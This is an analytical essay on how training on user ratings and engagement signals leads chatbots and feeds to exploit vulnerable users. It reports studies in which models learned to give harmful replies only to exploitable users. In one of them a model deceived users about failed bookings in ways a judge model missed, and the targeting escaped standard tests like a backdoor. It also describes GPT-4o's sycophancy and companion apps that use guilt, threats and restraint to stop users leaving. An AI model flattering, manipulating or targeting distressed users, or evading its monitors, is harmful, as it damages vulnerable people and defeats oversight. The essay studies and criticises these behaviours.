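Let $p$ be the share of users who are exploitable. Suppose that replacing a sensible reply with a harmful one raises an exploitable user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $\ell$. If the model gives harmful replies to a share $t$ of exploitable users and a share $f$ of the others, its average rating changes by

$$\Delta = p\,t\,g - (1-p)\,f\,\ell.$$

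A model that gives harmful replies to everyone has $t = f = 1$. With $p = 0.02$, this raises the average rating only if $g$ is more than 49 times $\ell$. Ratings run from 1 to 10, so $g$ can't exceed 9, and the average falls if other users mark the model down by even 0.2 points. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give harmful replies only to exploitable users, so $t = 1$ and $f = 0$. Its average rises by $pg$, which is positive however few exploitable users there are. Treating both groups well gives a lower average, so the training pushes the model towards targeting.

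Exploitable users can have a large influence on training even when they are rare, because the training doesn't learn from all conversations equally. In the paper's pseudocode, only the top sixteenth of all the conversations in a round become positive examples, so a group making up 2% of users could supply up to about a third of those examples.

### Targeting without a flag

The notes in the 2% experiment come close to a vulnerability flag, since they more or less state that the user is easily led. Williams and colleagues worried about this too, and ran follow-ups in which the model had to find exploitable users some other way:

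- With no notes, but a message that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With no notes and a message that gave little away, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one turn but had no trouble after two.
- With identical openings for both groups, it could learn who was exploitable only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
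- With notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned that people who liked red were exploitable and people who liked blue were not. This too was faster than learning from gullibility.

The last result seems odd, since gullibility is a much better clue than a colour. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with them, so it learns more slowly what they reward. If so, removing an explicit label could remove some protection.

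Half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, so the results don't show that a model would find a 2% minority without notes. By the formula above, a model that sorted users only as accurately as it did in the identical-openings run would gain at 2% only if $g$ were more than 13 times $\ell$. But real conversations usually contain more clues than that run allowed. The colour works as a proxy, and a real product has far more informative ones, such as the user's account of their week.

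### Why the fixes partly failed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety datasets into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. This is likely because the datasets teach a model how to handle harmful requests in general. They contain few users who resemble the exploitable group, so they do little to change what the model has learned about that group.

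The second fix used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk, the judge removed the blatant cases, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained and produced blatant ones anyway. In booking assistance, the judge's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had worked and instead suggested that the user might not want the trip after all, for example because of the weather. The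 judge often missed this. A filter like this shifts the reward to the manipulative replies that it is least able to recognise.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and one test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model.

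The test questions include no notes about a dependent user and no requests for permission to relapse, so they never trigger the learned behaviour. In this respect it resembles a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The behaviour is also hard to see in averages, because a model that harms every exploitable user and nobody else still behaves well in 98% of conversations.

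Adding safety data made the models look less harmful on these tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the scores would have concluded that the fix had worked. A judge model could detect the overt cases when it was given conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has those. An outside tester would have to compare how the model responds to different kinds of users.

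### Limits of the experiment

The researchers decided which users were exploitable, wrote the traits that identified them and instructed another model to rate conversations accordingly. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Some details were also unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and, in the action advice scenario, the user who took the risk always enjoyed it. The researchers had a score for every conversation, whereas real users rate few replies.

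The models were small even for 2024, and the 2% result comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A larger model might spot vulnerable users more easily, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The researchers expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective, especially over long conversations. Their attempts with conversations of up to ten turns produced no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

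Still, the effect in the experiment requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, and a product with hundreds of millions of users very likely has some. Testing this directly would mean deliberately training a chatbot on the ratings of vulnerable people, which would be hard to justify.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI came closest to running such a test, by accident, in April 2025, when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' ratings. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it saw, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

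OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to how fresh the training data was. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put more of the blame on ratings. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and report that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

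The update passed OpenAI's tests for much the same reason that the small models had passed theirs. OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of the tests it did run generally looked good. Adding a sycophancy test was sensible, but such tests can miss the problem, since Williams and colleagues' models had passed two of them.

OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The update therefore can't have used flags from such a search.

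There is no evidence that the updated GPT-4o treated vulnerable users differently. It flattered everybody, which is probably why the problem came to light so quickly. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. If it had flattered only a dependent 2% of users, far fewer people would have seen the flattery and mocked it.

Withdrawing the April update did not end the problem either. OpenAI restored the March version, which was among the last couple of updates that Sam Altman called too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases aren't tied to the April update, which lasted only days, and they don't show that training on ratings caused any of the crises.

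In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. It would be an improvement to ask users months later whether the chatbot had been good for them, but not to count how often they return, since dependent users return often. The same reporting describes an October 2025 memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, after the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users.

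### Later work on real ratings and larger models

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the targeting result on a larger model, but several later studies test parts of the argument.

The closest on the training side is Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Meta to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on replies. They chose this signal partly because it went with retention. When the share of a user's reactions that were hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the user had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The researchers combined the new reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions on real users:

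| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Users leave these reactions on only about one message in a thousand, so even a 28% rise is small in absolute terms. Among the most common uses, the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People are most likely to be lonely or upset in these conversations, although the results are broken down by type of conversation and don't show which users responded. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, much as in the smaller experiment.

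But the reward also taught the chatbot to end conversations, even though the signal had been chosen for its link to retention. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained one sometimes said "bye" repeatedly. In one example, a user says that their day is going badly, and the higher-scoring reply adds a list of places to get support. The effect of a given reward on distressed users is hard to predict, which is a reason to test for it before release.

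Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort the user's beliefs or values, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average, even where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The pattern reversed where they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. Raw ratings from real people therefore reward some replies that may harm them, as the simulations assumed. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

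The same study gives some reason to think that developers can avoid the problem. On 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful replies, choosing replies that scored well on a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, barely changed the rate of harmful replies. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage such replies.

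Other rewards based on approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to win over simulated audiences. On a simulated social network, engagement rose 7.5% while the promotion of harmful behaviour rose 16.3%, although the models were told to stay truthful. Training on user ratings also creates a security problem. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that ratings from very few users can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

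The best evidence on newer models involves no training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions and had them advise simulated customers. Each customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the customer felt calm in one version and too anxious to think straight in the other. The researchers counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to do what the company wanted. They then measured how much more the sales goal raised that rate for the anxious customer than for the calm one.

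Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way. Across the nine open models, anxiety added 6.7 percentage points and money trouble added 10.4. For the newest Gemini model, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. The models usually presented the company's preferred option to anxious customers as a relief. They had only a goal and one sentence from the customer to work from, with no flag.

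Two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting of this kind. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money. So a model can detect a customer's distress without exploiting it. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only single replies to a written instruction. Many rounds of training that reward exploitation might have a stronger effect than an instruction.

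### Changing the objective

Keeping crisis flags completely out of the training loop would not have changed Williams and colleagues' therapy results, because the conversation and a reward for pleasing the user were enough to produce them. Deleting flags is still worthwhile because it prevents their direct use in things like advertising segments and notification lists. But a developer who wants to stop training from exploiting distress has to change the reward.

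A developer could give user ratings a small weight, as in the milder of Meta's two trained versions. It could also have annotators or a judge model assess whether a reply was good for the user, though the booking experiment shows how a judge can be fooled. Or it could ignore ratings from conversations in which the user shows distress, so that the model isn't rewarded for pleasing someone in crisis.

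The last option uses distress signals, because it requires a crisis classifier inside the training pipeline. A rule against any use of those signals in training would therefore prohibit it. A better rule would let developers use the signals to exclude conversations from an engagement reward, but not to choose or score replies for engagement.

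## Companion apps: emotional appeals when users try to leave

Companion apps earn more when people keep talking to them, through subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes ads. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which is a clearer signal than most apps get that someone is about to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a goodbye in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged.

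### How the apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers tested six apps from the Google Play store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six categories:

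| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user can't go without permission, for example by "grabbing" their arm | 13% |
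| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies fit two categories.

Across the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200, so a companion app can evidently operate without these tactics.

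The 37% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. A language model wrote the user's side of the small talk and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to make anyone stay. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so a clingy reply may come from a character that somebody wrote to be clingy. The company still decides which characters to offer, but that is different from writing the reply itself.

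### What the appeals achieve

To test whether these lines work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and got either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

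| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Effect size (d) | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | – | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 1.31 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 0.61 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 0.67 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 0.53 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 0.43 | 42 | 70 |

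The effect size is Cohen's d, which expresses the difference in messages from the neutral group in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

All five replies kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the fear-of-missing-out reply: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The effect is large, but the multiple is so high mainly because people who got a friendly farewell sent almost nothing. The gain in time was about 80 seconds.

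Enjoyment didn't explain why people kept chatting in any of the five groups. Curiosity explained it in the fear-of-missing-out group, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including 43% of those whose companion had just described grabbing them by the arm.

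A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship between the user and the app.

The closest the study came to measuring trust was asking readers what they would do about the app. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made readers much more likely to say they would quit, and to say they would warn others (d = 1.21 and 1.00). The fear-of-missing-out reply had no significant effect on either, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

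The most effective tactic was also among those people objected to least, so customers' disapproval probably won't get rid of it. A company that tests its farewells and watches for complaints would drop messages in which the companion grabs the user's arm and keep those that promise "one more thing". But this inference rests on people's reactions to a single exchange with a fictional product, and they may react differently after seeing the tactic fifty times.

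### Training a companion to keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these tactics come from training, developers' instructions or somewhere else. Among the companies they audited, Chai has given an unusually detailed account of how it made a companion more engaging. The system that Irvine and colleagues described in 2023 used a chat model of 6 billion parameters and a reward model that could be as small as 124 million. It is tiny by current standards, but it clearly shows how a companion can be optimized for engagement.

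Chai started with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and labelled the replies by what the user did next. For reply $i$ in a conversation of $N$ exchanges, the main label was

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least $K$ more messages. Setting $K$ to 2 worked best. A second label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The team also tried star ratings, which lengthened conversations much less. The app used the trained reward model to pick the best of four candidate replies to each message.

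To measure retention, the team gave separate groups of new users different versions of the reward model and followed them for thirty days. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
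| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The paper gives only relative changes. For example, if 10% of users had still been active on day 30 without the reward model, a 30% gain would have raised that to about 13%. The paper is also a rough draft by people with a stake in the product, and a few of its results still have "X%" in place of a number.

Even so, in the table, predicting whether the user would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Apparently, different things keep people in a chat and bring them back later. The farewell experiments measured only what keeps people in a chat, so we can't tell from them whether manipulative goodbyes retain users or slowly drive them away.

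When a user says goodbye, the label has the same flaw as in the earlier example of the midnight message and the helpline. A reply that wishes the user good night gets a 0 if they then leave, while one that keeps them for two more messages gets a 1. A reward model trained on enough of these labels would learn to favour replies that delay the user.

Irvine and colleagues don't report how training affected their chatbots' responses to goodbyes, and other evidence complicates the link between engagement training and emotional appeals. Chai had the lowest rate of these appeals among the five commercial apps in the 2025 audit, perhaps because it had changed its system by then. The choice of training label also matters a lot, since a chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye more often.

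### Ending the relationship

Some users want to leave a companion for good, not just end a conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had dated a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman wanted to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, which another user had based on a book character with a mental illness. It said it would kill itself, which left her scared to try another AI relationship. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app after her exams began to doubt the decision during the farewell conversation.

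One user of an app called BIMOBIMO said that when she argued with her companion, it would block her and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

Two of the milder cases bear more directly on distress signals. A man told his companion on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that he felt a bit down. It comforted him, and when he said he felt better, it asked him to say more about his feelings and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Another man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he ended up asking about the worries it had expressed instead. In both cases the chatbot responded to a low mood in a way that prolonged the conversation, and it needed only the user's last message to do so.

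The participants were a small group of volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but they saw the chatbots' messages, not the companies' design decisions.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests why such appeals might work. Psychologists distinguish an attachment system, which makes people seek comfort from someone reliable when they are upset, from a caregiving system, which makes them comfort others who seem upset. A companion that claims it will suffer if the user leaves could engage both, so leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning somebody who appears to need help.

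In one survey, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. In another, users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet.

The caregiving part is still mostly prediction. De Freitas makes two predictions that nobody has tested:

- If an experimenter strengthens a user's attachment to a companion, for instance through personalization, appeals to the user's care should keep them longer.
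- If companions displace human relationships, feelings of responsibility and guilt towards the companion should account for part of it, separately from the comfort that users get.

The farewell experiment so far gives little support to the idea that appeals to care keep users from leaving. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is an almost pure appeal to care, and it kept people for the shortest time of the five messages. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement. But this wasn't a fair test, because participants spent only fifteen minutes with the companion, Jessie, and the researchers had doubted beforehand that this would produce much guilt. A fair test would need people who are already attached to their companion, which raises ethical problems.

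Some users benefit from these products. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. The relief continued through a week of daily use but didn't build up. In one study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports, but even if only a fraction are accurate, that would matter a great deal. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. None of this is evidence that the benefits depend on making it hard to leave.

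### What companies do with signs of distress

The studies show that companion apps put emotional pressure on people who try to leave, but not that a distress flag triggered it. In the audit, the simulated users made small talk on new accounts or in new chats, so the apps had no distress to react to, and the appeals seem to have been default behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the apps push harder on someone who is lonely or in crisis. An outsider could run one by repeating the audit with matched pairs of simulated users, one cheerful and one distressed, much as Jiang and colleagues did with customers and hidden sales goals. With 1,000 goodbyes of each kind, the test could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points.

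The evidence is better on the reuse of conversations in general. Chai trained its engagement model on chats from an app whose characters act as friends and mentors, and its method doesn't include a step for setting aside conversations about distress. With 50 million excerpts, some of those users were almost certainly in distress. Their messages then helped teach a model what keeps people talking, because they were used as ordinary text and not as a sign that someone was struggling. Irvine and colleagues also announced they were publicly releasing the conversations in anonymised form.

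Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, bringing the question of what a company may do with users' chats before a bankruptcy court. According to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the company is offering its app, AI models, user accounts, advertising data and chats as a package. The opening bid is $10 million. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that state attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The opening bid for the whole package is therefore less than 50 cents per US account.

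Character.AI argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office calls the policy "ambiguous". The office also pointed out that the chatbot gave users a very different impression, describing itself as "a safe, confidential space" when asked whether conversations were private (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A character posing as a therapist told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to the states' filing quoted in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Few users will have read the policy, and those who asked the chatbot about privacy were falsely reassured.

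According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), forty-two attorneys general have objected to the sale, and the court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. Disney has bid separately for a licence to some of the technology, and Character.AI says the licence would not give Disney access to user data.

None of these accounts of the case shows that Character.AI used signs of distress to retain users or target ads, but the sale would make such reuse easier. A buyer would receive both the chats and the advertising data, even if Character.AI had carefully kept them apart, and the only limits on combining them might be existing law and any conditions the court imposes. Replika's maker was also fined €5 million in Italy over its handling of data. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) links that fine partly to age checks.

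The most direct attempt to find out what companies do came from the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power to conduct studies that doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days, and several of its questions go straight to the point:

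- how the company makes money from each product, and any link it has drawn between revenue and how much people use the product
- what it has done, or plans to do, to make chats longer or more frequent
- whether it assigns profiles to users based on what they write
- which wording or behaviour by minors triggers a review or intervention
- what summaries or inferences it generates from chats, for what purposes, who can access them, and whether it shares or sells them

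Full answers to the last question would show whether any of the seven companies reuses a crisis flag for retention or marketing. Character.AI responded to the inquiry publicly but in general terms, saying that its characters are fictional and that it keeps adding safety features (Truță, 2025, *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*). De Freitas and colleagues include no replies from the companies they audited.

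The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October seem to be a separate matter (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Even in a finished report, the FTC might not identify which company did what, because the order commits it to reporting confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The order also went to the maker of Character.AI but not to the makers of Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, the other four apps that used manipulative farewells in the audit.

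## Facebook and Instagram: emotional states in advertising and ranking

Outsiders mostly have to guess what companion apps do with signs of distress. They know more about Meta's Facebook and Instagram because documents have leaked, a former executive has testified and a senator has published staff messages. This material covers advertising and the ranking of ordinary posts, and Meta disputes much of critics' interpretation of it.

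### Insecure teenagers and deleted selfies

On 1 May 2017, The Australian's *Facebook targets 'insecure' young people* described a 23-page internal Facebook document. The newspaper reported that Facebook allowed advertisers to target Australians as young as 14 when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". According to The Conversation, the document's analysis covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work, and purportedly detected when they felt stressed, anxious, useless or a failure. Researchers working with Facebook data had also found that young people tended to express anticipation early in the week and reflection at the weekend, which could help marketers time campaigns.

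Facebook admitted that the document existed, as Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reported, but denied the main accusation. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article misleading and said the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher did the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody used it to target ads. Facebook conceded that the work had skipped its normal review process for research and that an advertiser had received it.

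Both sides agree that Facebook analysed young people's emotions and gave the results to an advertiser, but they disagree about whether an advertiser could pay to reach teenagers who were feeling worthless.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy, said in 2025 that the targeting had been real. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*), she said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and told advertisers that this was a good time to show them an ad. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product, and the deletion "is taken as a signal and then shared with advertisers".

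A deleted selfie would be the hardest kind of proxy for distress to keep away from an optimizer, because the girl hasn't told anyone she feels bad and the app has to process the deletion to remove the photo.

Wynn-Williams was a senior insider testifying under oath, but she worked in policy rather than on the ad system, and she didn't cite a document when she described the selfies. She was also in a legal dispute with Meta, which had obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting her memoir. Meta called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document she had provided, possibly the 2017 one, showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers.

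A week later, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2025) published text messages in which Facebook staff discussed how to answer The Australian. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether it was true that "[w]e can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity". Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee called the matter a slippery slope because there was "some level of [behavioral] targeting".

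These messages show that senior staff couldn't rule out emotional targeting, which is different from showing that it happened. The way ad auctions usually work suggests why ruling it out might have been difficult. Roughly speaking, an ad system ranks each ad by its expected value:

$$\text{value} = \text{bid} \times P(\text{purchase} \mid \text{user}, \text{ad}).$$

Suppose a cosmetics company bids \$20 per sale and the system estimates that a girl has a 0.1% chance of buying. The ad is worth 2 cents and loses the auction to a game ad worth 4 cents. If the system has learned that people who have just deleted a photo are three times as likely to buy, and the girl has just deleted one, the cosmetics ad is worth 6 cents and wins. This happens even though the advertiser targeted only girls who like make-up and nobody at Facebook wrote a rule about sadness.

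Nobody has shown that Facebook's system learned this. If it had, the company could still have said truthfully that it offered no tools for targeting emotional states, since that statement is about what advertisers can select. The same goes for saying that nobody used the Australian analysis to target ads, since the system would have found the pattern in users' behaviour by itself.

Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta directly whether it targets ads by emotional state. Meta sent some research that was already public and pointed to its policy on requests for new targeting segments, which it had updated after the 2017 story. It did not question the accuracy of the messages. In a September 2025 letter, published in his office's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), Grassley and two other senators complained that Meta had still not fully answered.

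The senators also cited a draft presentation about a 2014 Facebook study of the emotional triggers that lead young people to share branded content. The study covered 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, and the presentation listed brands and sales staff among its audiences. The senators wrote that this appears to contradict Facebook's 2017 denial. That seems too strong, because such a study could help a company design ads that appeal to insecure teenagers in general, but it doesn't identify which teenagers feel insecure at a given moment. On 22 July 2026, Grassley was still asking for a full response (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026).

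### How a feed can find vulnerable teenagers

Ranking decides which unpaid posts people see, and it can pick out vulnerable users much as an ad auction can. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of teenagers on Instagram, and the full report appears in Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. They looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, which Instagram's rules allow. This included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

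This content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The 223 were 19% of the sample but, assuming everyone saw the same number of posts, received 43% of these posts. They also saw about twice as much material that Meta classifies under headings such as risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering (27% against 13.6%).

A ranking system can produce a gap like this without knowing how anyone feels. In a typical feed, the system gives a post $c$ a score for user $u$ by adding up the actions it expects the user to take:

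$$\text{score}(u,c) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, c).$$

Here $a$ stands for an action, such as liking a post, sharing it or watching to the end, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose a girl pauses over a picture of somebody's flat stomach because she is comparing it with her own. The system records a few more seconds of attention and raises its estimate for similar pictures. It can't distinguish painful comparison from enjoyment, because both can produce the same pause. She then sees more such pictures, which gives her more chances to pause.

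A toy model shows how quickly this can add up. Let $s$ be the share of body-focused posts in her feed, and suppose she gives each one $r$ times as much attention as an ordinary post. If the system sets each type's next share in proportion to the attention it received, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{rs}{rs + 1 - s}.$$

If the share starts at 3.3% and $r$ is 1.5, it rises to 4.9%, then 7.1%, then 10.3%. A modest difference in attention could therefore be enough to produce a gap about as large as the one Meta found in three updates. The model is too simple to describe Instagram, because these posts would fill the whole feed if it kept running, whereas real systems mix in other material and people get bored.

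Meta's study doesn't show that this happened. The researchers wrote that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings". The posts might make teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already feel bad might look for them. Something else, such as taking up ballet or having friends who are always on diets, could also lead teenagers both to see the posts and to feel bad. Teenagers may be wrong about why they feel bad, so asking how people felt after using Instagram, as the survey did, doesn't establish that the posts were the cause.

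Meta could distinguish between these explanations by reducing such posts for a random half of a group of teenagers and asking the whole group the same question some months later. It could also estimate how much the ranking system contributes by comparing posts from accounts that a teenager follows or searches for with posts that Instagram recommended. If the gap existed only in the first kind, the teenagers' own choices would explain most of it.

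Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor who reviewed the study at Reuters' request, called its methodology robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than search. That makes it more likely that ranking contributed. But "profiles" is misleading if it suggests that Instagram had labelled these teenagers as vulnerable, because the study gives no evidence of that and the ranking system could show them more harmful content without such a label.

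Meta's ordinary safety filters would hardly have helped, because they missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built them to catch posts that broke its rules, and had only recently started work on an algorithm to detect this other content.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research was proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see on Instagram. The company deserves some credit for doing the study. Its researchers found the disparity by linking teenagers' reports of distress to the content they had seen, an analysis that a complete ban on combining the two would have prevented.

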